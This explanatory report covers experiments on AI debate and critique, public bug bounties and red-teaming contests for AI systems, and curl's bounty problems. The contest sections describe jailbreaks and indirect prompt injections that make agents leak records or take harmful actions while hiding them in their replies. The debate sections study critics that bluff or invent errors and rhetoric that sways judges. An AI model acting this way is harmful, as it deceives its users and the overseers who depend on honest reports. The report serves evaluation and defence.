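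The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. The figures for checking are also less certain than the scores, because a Claude model reviewed the transcripts and no person tested its labels. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that debate helps just by giving the judge more text. Adding a second consultant, who proposed and defended another answer, did not measurably help the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

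Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that benefited from criticism, judges gave the same ruling with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. The researchers think this is because further argument rarely changes the result once a judge has seen an objection and is willing to check it. A single critique is also cheaper. For the larger Qwen pairing, the critique and ruling cost about 2 cents per problem, while a full debate cost about 6 cents. A reply may help more against a critic that has learned to bluff, as it did when Google DeepMind trained a critic against a weakened judge.

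### Missed errors and invented ones

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The share of rulings that accepted a wrong answer fell from 16% under consultancy to 9% in debate for the Qwen judge, from 18% to 8% for Gemini, and from 28% to 19% for Opus. None of the three rejected more correct answers than before, whereas judges facing a critic trained to win sometimes did.

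In all five pairings, critics missed errors more often than they invented them. They objected to a correct answer in 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it's much easier to write a plausible but false account of what a program does than to invent a broken rule that fits several worked examples of a puzzle. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updates a counter, so it got the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated its trace.

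These rates look small partly because critics agreed with most answers. In the last pairing, a third of the objections were to correct answers, so a sponsor who accepted every objection would have revised one right answer for every two wrong ones. Critics made these mistaken objections even though they had been told in the rules that they would lose if they disputed an answer the judge accepted.

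Judges sometimes appear to make mistakes because the answer key is wrong. In earlier experiments by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this mainly to ambiguous questions and faulty tests. One question asked for a series of dates including the first and last day, but its test required nine dates for 1 to 10 January. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, but their answers were marked wrong. An automated review that used the debate transcripts flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. A sponsor who grades critics against an answer key should therefore investigate any disagreement with the key before counting it as a critic's mistake.

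### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on facts about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, a judge had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research into them. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

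The study divided 507 human participants among five experiments. In the main debate experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With standard consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance, but the consultant made participants more confident.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group started below chance. People who forgot the debate and guessed again would have moved from 41% to about 50%. Comparing the final 57.6% with chance, or with the consultancy group's 48.8%, suggests a benefit of 8 or 9 points. Two other experiments used the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

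The human judges' confidence gave some indication of when to trust them. Across the main debate experiment and the human discussion groups, 61% of judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A sponsor could send the less confident judgments to a second judge, but a high threshold would mean repeating most of the work, since only 28% of judgments reached a confidence of 85.

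Model judges were mostly more accurate than people at the start, probably because they had learned the facts in training. The table shows the results for models with no belief imposed on them.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
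| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model from Google, are statistically significant. Gemma answered many of the questions correctly on its own, but did slightly worse than chance after reading a stronger model's arguments against the correct answers. This kind of debate always includes an argument for the false statement, so a judge that can't evaluate the arguments may do better without the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

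To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a false view of the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this role from 4% to 20%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The judges were told to answer from the assigned view but also to revise it if they saw strong enough reasons, so the results may reflect how each model reconciled those instructions and are weak evidence about how models revise beliefs.

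### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), models debated who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides could use the same facts from the story but could not invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: repeating a favourable early impression, adding length, using jargon, or committing logical fallacies such as treating what happened first as the cause of what followed.

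Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between a side's share of the verdicts when it used a technique and its share when its opponent did. If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the manipulator would win 58.6% of the time and its opponent 41.4%.

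The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None was significant alone, since each was based on only about a fifth of the participants. The experiment is therefore evidence that such techniques work in general, but not that any particular one does. It gives no reason to think banning jargon would help more than limiting length.

The 8.6 points may be higher than a typical attempt would achieve. Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six model judges. They kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and regenerated the rest. Training might similarly lead a critic to keep arguments that worked on a judge, but this experiment didn't test whether models discover the techniques themselves.

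The techniques helped whichever side used them, so they didn't favour false accusations. If both sides learned them equally well, the effects might partly cancel. But a debater who can win by writing more has less reason to find better evidence, and the judge's verdict is then a less reliable sign of who was right.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is much larger than the effect of the techniques, but speaking order may not be the cause. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to run each story in both orders.

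Whichever explanation is correct, people were right only about half the time. Those who said they relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their choice. Directing judges towards such evidence might help, but the physical evidence may also have revealed more in some stories than in others.

Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, and the rest chose it 63% of the time. But people identified the side after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Fewer than a third of those who saw a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side, so a sponsor can't rely on judges to notice.

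### Panels of judges

If one judge is easy to sway, a sponsor might use several. The theoretical case for juries assumes that their members make different mistakes, but in practice their mistakes have overlapped enough to limit the gain.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments with people, group votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate, because individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after it. Voting added about 1 point to that, and weighted voting about 4. A majority of three independent judges who were each right 61.3% of the time would be right about 67% of the time. When people discussed the debate for a few minutes instead of voting, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

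Discussion sometimes made panels of model judges less accurate. The researchers built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some a true belief and others a false one, so that one side had a majority of one. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority. In panels of seven, 17% of the minority judges who were right changed their answers, compared with 9% of those who were wrong. Increasing the panel from three to seven judges did not significantly change its accuracy.

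Panels that mixed different models did better. When the researchers drew seven judges from five models, 11% of outnumbered judges who were right gave in to the majority, compared with 28% of those who were wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds to act out, so the benefit may not have come from the mixture of models alone. They didn't test voting with mixed panels.

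For simple right-or-wrong rulings, a panel of judges may not be worth the extra computation. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models graded 64,824 answers to mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time, effectively a tie with Phi-4, and the worst 88.82%. Each panel needed three times as many rulings as a single judge.

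The reason is that strong judges tend to fail on the same answers. If each of *K* judges has an error rate *e*, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*, the variance of the panel's share of wrong votes is

e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

Averaging three judges with independent errors reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is still 93% of a single judge's, so the second and third judges add little.

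Laddha and colleagues also let three judges discuss their verdicts for up to five rounds, and every panel did worse than its strongest member alone. The best panel used a single model and scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for that model working alone. Panels that mixed different models scored at most 84.5%, 3.3 points below their strongest member. The researchers suggest that judges have little to discuss when they share only their verdicts, and that a judge who is confidently wrong can sway one who was right. Mixed panels did help in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but those judges had read arguments on both sides and started with opposite beliefs. Laddha and colleagues' judges had the reference answer and mostly had to compare the student's answer with it, so they had little to learn from one another.

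### How the judge's starting point changes the result

Much of the disagreement among these experiments comes from differences in how well the judge could do without help. Elasky and colleagues tested this by keeping the debates from their first pairing and replacing the judge with a model as large as the critic. The judge's score when it saw only the answer rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but its score with one critique stayed at 0.85. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With simpler instructions as well, the advantage was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

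The instructions mattered because they had lowered the baseline score. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example. In some debates where the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program was right, the judge invented a bug and overruled them. Removing those instructions raised the smaller judge's consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 but hardly affected its debate score. However, gpt-oss-20B did worse without them. To measure what a critic adds, a sponsor first needs to find the best instructions for judging without one.

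A low starting point doesn't guarantee a gain, as Gemma and the smallest Qwen judge show. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still evaluate their arguments. People don't fit this pattern well, because they gained even though their knowledge gap with Claude Opus was presumably the largest. They may be better than small models at weighing unfamiliar arguments, but the experiment didn't vary that ability separately.

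The task also determines how much checking a judge can do. A judge can trace a program on the input that a critic names, or compare a puzzle's rule with its examples. But a judge can't tell from a debate alone whether an aircraft market existed in the 1970s, and must decide which side sounds more reliable. The detective stories fall between these cases, because the debates contained the main facts but the judges still had to interpret them.

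The rules for the critic differed too. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, and it usually did. Carro and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, assigned one side to argue for a falsehood in every debate, so half of the arguments their judges read were for the wrong answer. Letting the critic agree is closer to a scheme in which critics speak up only when they believe they have found an error, while assigning a side is closer to one in which critics earn nothing by agreeing.

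Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge together before using them, on a small set of answers whose correctness is known. The sponsor compares the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone, then looks at whether the judge checks objections or merely repeats them. The sponsor would have to repeat the test after any training, since a judge that used to benefit from a critic may start to do worse with one.

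## Public bounties and red-teaming contests for AI systems

AI developers pay outsiders mostly for evidence that a system can do harm, and seldom for finding ordinary mistakes or contradictions. Their programmes have collected tens of thousands of successful attacks. But the published results of the largest programmes don't compare how a system handles similar new attacks before and after a repair, so they can't show that paying for attacks made any system more reliable.

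Bounties usually stay open for months or years, whereas a red-teaming contest lasts days or weeks and offers prizes to people who attack a system deliberately to find its weaknesses. Two kinds of attack recur in the rules of both. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. (An agent is a model that can act, for example by sending messages, editing files or buying things.)

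### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has run a bounty for security flaws since April 2023. An older version of the rules excluded problems with the content of model responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, unless they had a verifiable effect on security. OpenAI's reason was that these problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The exclusion appeared under an instruction, in capital letters, not to skim, which suggests that many people had been sending such reports anyway.

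Under another rule, anyone who claims to have escaped ChatGPT's sandbox must attach the output of a standard command. The sandbox is an environment where ChatGPT can run code, sealed off from OpenAI's own computers, and a user may mistake running code there for a break-in. The rules show what the output looks like from inside the sandbox, so honest bounty hunters can catch this mistake before they send the report.

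In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security flaws. Its conditions vary with the type of report. OpenAI doesn't explain most of these conditions, so the last column of the table is inferred from the ways critics can game a payment.

| Condition | Reports it applies to | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works at least 50% of the time | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent | Sending in one lucky result from many tries |
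| Plausible and material harm | Harmful agent actions that the rules don't list | Triviality |
| A direct path to user harm, and a specific fix | Flaws outside all the listed categories | Complaints that nobody can act on |
| No content bypasses without demonstrable impact, such as rude language or facts that a search engine would find | All reports | Mass-produced trivial reports |

The 50% rule matters because a model's response can vary from one try to the next. An attack that works 5% of the time will produce about five successes in 100 tries, and a hunter could submit only those. If the judge repeated the attack ten times and required five successes, the attack would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing. But the rule also excludes some serious flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks 5% of the agents that read it, which would be 5,000 out of 100,000.

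OpenAI's bug bounty programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear recommendations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI both sponsors the programme and decides how much to pay. Asking for a fix can put outsiders at a disadvantage, because they can't see how OpenAI trained a model or set up its safeguards, and may find a real flaw without knowing how to repair it. The rule may also favour flaws that a developer can patch one at a time over those that would require retraining.

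### Higher payments and quality bonuses

The largest payments are for security flaws. OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, in an announcement titled *Security on the path to AGI*. It raised payments again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now has a base bounty of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

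Bonuses multiply the base. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, a flaw in a recently launched feature earns 1.30 times as much, and a high-quality report 1.15 times as much. A loyalty scheme with five tiers adds a third multiplier, which the published maximum implies is also 1.15 at the top tier:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

A flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click used to earn $6,500 from OpenAI. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of the new reward, about $51,577, which comes from applying the same multipliers to a $30,000 base.

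In the payoff model, raising the bounty alone makes false reports more tempting. The quality bonus works against this because a high-quality report includes a proof that engineers can run, which is hard to produce for a nonexistent flaw. The loyalty bonus could also penalize bad reports if they lower a hunter's standing. Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present the changes as a response to unreliable AI-written reports.

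These increases don't apply to the safety bounty. A hunter who can earn up to $172,000 for reporting a software flaw but only up to $7,500 for reporting harmful model behaviour has a reason to focus on the software.

### Invited biology bounties

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but pays invited researchers to look for some of them. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions in a set. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the set to five questions and limited the test to the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

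In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement included no results from the earlier rounds.

Fixed questions leave little room for trivial or exaggerated reports because a prompt either gets all the answers or fails, though OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, only the first entrant to succeed could win the $25,000, so a win would not show how many weaknesses the model had. Even if OpenAI published the outcomes, comparing the two rounds would be difficult because the model, the product and the number of questions all changed.

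### Flaw reports at DEF CON

An August 2024 event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, came closer to paying for contradictions. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

Participants had to submit reports showing that the model violated its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims that no model could meet. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes used a rubric to judge whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the documentation. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. The software recorded every prompt and response so that participants couldn't misrepresent the model by showing only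 its failures. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaws weren't significant. The most common problem was that a report showed one example of a known type of failure, when the panel wanted evidence of a pattern. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying the $50 bounty for jailbreaks.

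McGregor and colleagues still think the small payments were worthwhile. One security engineer started with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them, and again when it changed the rule. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate general failures and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, bringing his total earnings to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so a rule excluding trivial reports from the start might also have lost some valuable ones.

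They do not give the number of accepted reports, and it can't be worked out from the amount paid. If all the money apart from the $1,000 prize went on $50 and $500 bounties, it could have paid for between 20 and 110 reports.

Repairs during the event were edits to the documentation. For example, a participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation could be read as supporting that use, so the panel added a statement that OLMo was not suitable for legal advice. This removed the contradiction between the model and its documentation but did not change the model's answers. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to help improve later versions of OLMo and its safety filter, but they did not report a new test.

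Many of the reports also had a common cause. When the filter detected a harmful prompt, OLMo was prompted again with an added instruction to refuse, which didn't always work. Changing that setting to a guaranteed refusal could have made dozens of reports obsolete, or none, depending on how many relied on that weakness.

### Anthropic's public test of its classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Claude model protected by classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and responses for dangerous content. By Anthropic's count, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages in about a week. Four got past all eight levels of the test, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000.

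In an earlier invited bounty, by contrast, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak in two months. But they were attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic had made the public version less restrictive, so the two results can't show whether the defence had improved. In May 2025, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack updated classifiers in another bounty, but under different terms from the public test.

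### Gray Swan's contests

The security company Gray Swan runs the largest contests with published data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models from several developers.

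AI judges made the initial rulings, and participants could appeal to human experts from British and American government institutes. Appeals probably corrected more wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances, since participants had no reason to appeal rulings in their favour. The organisers used a stricter AI judge when they later selected attacks for a permanent test set.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with 13 models and 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing what had happened. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with 7 as the threshold. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold on experience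 with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, see how the agent responded, and submit only the most promising ones. The judges accepted 12.8% of submissions, or 3.2% of all attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | DEF CON, August 2024 | Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
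|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 495 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | – | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Submitted for a ruling | 200 | – | 67,634 |
| Accepted | – | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize fund | $10,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Who ruled | Panel including the developer | AI judges, with human appeals | A program and an AI judge |
| Later tests | None reported | Old attacks on other models | New rounds |

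Neither type of follow-up test in the table measures the effect of a repair. After the spring 2025 contest, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attacks. Old attacks therefore often work on other models, but a developer could train a model to resist those 4,700 and still leave it open to new ones.

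Gray Swan has since repeated the later contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from Reflection AI, lists a round in the last quarter of 2025 and five more by August 2026. Participants make new attempts in each round, which is better than replaying old ones. But Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, so a change in the success rate could come from the scenarios or the models.

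Gray Swan relaunched its contest site in October 2026 with a competition that offered $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the competition, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. A person must supervise each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

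Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because the work has become more technical. A future contest might therefore produce fewer successful attacks even if the models were no safer.

### Why counts of findings don't measure reliability

The number of findings depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are. Suppose a system has *F* flaws and each attempt has a probability *p* of exposing any particular one. After *N* attempts, the expected number of different flaws found is

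F × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

If a system has 100 flaws and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given flaw, 500 attempts would find about 39 of them. If the developer then repairs half the flaws and raises the prize money, attracting 5,000 attempts, those attempts would find about 50. The count would rise even though the system had half as many flaws. The developer could also lower the count by cutting the prize, without repairing anything.

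Comparing the two Gray Swan contests by their number of successes can be misleading. The spring 2025 contest produced about seven times as many successes as the later one, but it also had about 4.3 times the prize money and 4.3 times as many participants. The share of attempts that succeeded was almost the same, at about 3.4% in the spring contest and 3.2% in the later one, so the drop in successes isn't evidence that agents had become much safer. The similar rates don't show that the agents were equally safe, because the models and scenarios were different and only the later contest required concealment.

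In the later contest, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If this had continued, a contest twice as long would have produced roughly twice as many successes. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, so the totals could change considerably if a few of them joined or left.

Several successful attacks can exploit the same flaw. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, but an attack with one word changed could still count again. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The spring contest rewarded people for their total successes, which gave them a reason to reuse a method wherever it worked.

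A bounty's scope also affects how many submissions it rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025. The bounty's rules excluded almost all of the models' own errors, so the total leaves them out. The total could also rise after November 2026 simply because OpenAI pays more, with a bonus for flaws in new features.

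Contests that pay only for new discoveries save the sponsor from paying for duplicates, but they also pay nobody to check whether an earlier repair worked. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest to find previously unreported vulnerabilities in two of its open models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, objects that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known and whether anyone had addressed them.

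Testing every model the same amount makes comparisons fairer. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It reported that finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

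Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. FAR.AI also drew on publicly documented techniques, so its result is little evidence of resistance to unpublished methods. FAR.AI describes its accompanying standard for developers as a minimum.

A developer could test a repair by entering the old and repaired versions in the same contest with their names hidden. Gray Swan already hides model names and shows the models in a different order to each participant. Both versions would face the same people, prizes and scenarios, so the difference in attack success rates would be a reasonable estimate of what the repair achieved against such attacks. It wouldn't show how often the system makes mistakes in ordinary use, because contestants are trying to make it fail.

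### Why ordinary contradictions seldom earn a bounty

OpenAI's security bounty excludes the content of model responses, so it pays nothing for a report that ChatGPT gave a 60% chance to a claim and 55% to its negation. The safety bounty would probably exclude the report too, because the inconsistency has no direct path to harm and no specific fix.

Contradictions are also too easy to find to pay for individually. On Paleka and colleagues' negation tests, o1-mini failed 58% of the time. At that rate, a script that asked 1,000 pairs of questions would find 580 contradictions. Even at $200 each, the lowest reward in the older security rules, OpenAI would pay $116,000, and the same script could find another 580 the next day.

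A rule based on the two-tier system at DEF CON could be more affordable. A sponsor could pay little or nothing for a single contradiction and much more for a demonstrated pattern, such as a type of question on which the model contradicts itself at least half the time. Critics would have to submit every question they asked, including those the model answered consistently. The sponsor could then retrain the model and test it on new questions of the same type, with known answers where possible, to see whether it had become more accurate as well as more consistent.

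## Bounties for errors in software and science

A scheme that pays critics also needs people to check what they report. The curl project, which maintains a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because too many of the reports were worthless. A few months later it was getting more reports than ever, and although most were good and curl paid for none of them, its maintainers still struggled to keep up. ERROR, a Swiss programme that pays experts to check published research, avoids getting too many reports by choosing which papers to check, but it had published only four complete reviews by July 2025.

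### What curl paid for

Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and online services, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws through the bounty platform HackerOne. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, says that by the time the program ended it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

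Handling the reports took time as well as bounty money. Stenberg (2025) explained in *Death by a thousand slops* that curl's security team had seven members, and that each report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each. A single report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of their combined time, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The team confirmed about 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities in 2024, but only about 5% in 2025 up to early July. If checking a report takes four person-hours, the team spent about 26 hours per confirmed vulnerability in 2024 and 80 in the first half of 2025. At $50 an hour, 80 hours would cost $4,000, more than three times the average bounty.

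Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model. One example on his list, marked critical, warned that the code changes for a known flaw were visible on the internet, where curl publishes all its code. If 20% were slop and 5% were genuine, about three-quarters were neither. He suspected that AI had written many of those too, but he couldn't tell, and they took just as long to check.

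### Attempts to stop the bad reports

In May 2025, the curl project began asking everyone who submitted a report whether they had used AI, and banning anyone whose report it judged to be slop. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg said he would charge people for the wasted time if he could.

The bans had little effect. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but a new user can abandon the account and open another, so the penalty for rejection in the payoff model is close to zero. Stenberg also considered a fee that curl would refund for proper reports. He expected it to reduce the number of bad reports, but thought it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

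Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. The reason given in its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, was "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Bad faith was probably only part of the explanation. Six months earlier, Stenberg had observed that many people sending slop seemed to believe they were helping, and warned that removing the money might not stop them.

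### Skilled users of AI tools

When curl introduced the bans, Stenberg had not seen a valid security report made with AI. The first came that August from Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that in September a researcher, Joshua Rogers, reported a real flaw in curl's code. Only another fault kept attackers from reaching it. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from it.

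More lists came from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. By mid-October the maintainers had worked through 809 items and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, as Stenberg (2025) reported in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Most of the fixes were for small mistakes such as memory leaks and mixed-up variables. One leak had been in the code for over a decade. Stenberg attributes much of the tools' success to the fact that they can read all the code at once. Older analysers had to build the program first, and curl has too many combinations of components for anyone to build them all.

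Few of the rejected items were plainly false, though 15% looks no better than the bounty's record in 2024. Many were real but too minor to be worth changing, so they were trivial critiques rather than fabricated ones. The items also took much less time to check. Two maintainers did most of the work on Rogers's first list in a couple of days, so even at 12 hours a day each, they spent less than 15 minutes per item. When someone the team trusts sends a list of ordinary bugs, three or four people don't have to treat each entry as a possible emergency.

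Rogers himself supported ending the bounty, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

### More reports without payment

When it ended the bounty, curl also moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*, counted only eight reports in the next month. Some slop arrived there too, as he had noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. GitHub proved unsuitable, partly because curl couldn't publish invalid reports there or label them as slop. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. New reports began arriving immediately.

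| Period | Did curl pay? | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | About 2 a week | 15–16% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| February 2026 | No | 8 in the month | 1 of the 8 |
| April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 average | 15–16% or more |
| May 2026 | No | More than 1 a day | – |

By April, slop was no longer a problem. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, found that nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance, but most were of very high quality. More of the reports that didn't describe a vulnerability still described a bug. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that curl received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it had received over two months two years earlier.

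Reports improved after curl ended its bounty, but it is hard to say how much ending it contributed. Removing the money may have discouraged people who were sending worthless reports to get paid, but curl also changed platforms twice in about a month, and AI tools were improving throughout. The change did not keep the number of reports down for long.

Curl also did not need to pay to find serious flaws. In late May, Stenberg (2026) projected in *The pressure* that curl would publish at least 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas the bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years. For curl's 14 October release, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023.

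Other projects may not be as fortunate as curl, because some of its unpaid critics had other reasons to look for errors. For example, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code with OpenAI, as Stenberg (2026) mentioned in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and found 22 issues, including one vulnerability. A company that wants to demonstrate its tools gains more from finding a flaw in curl than in a little-known program.

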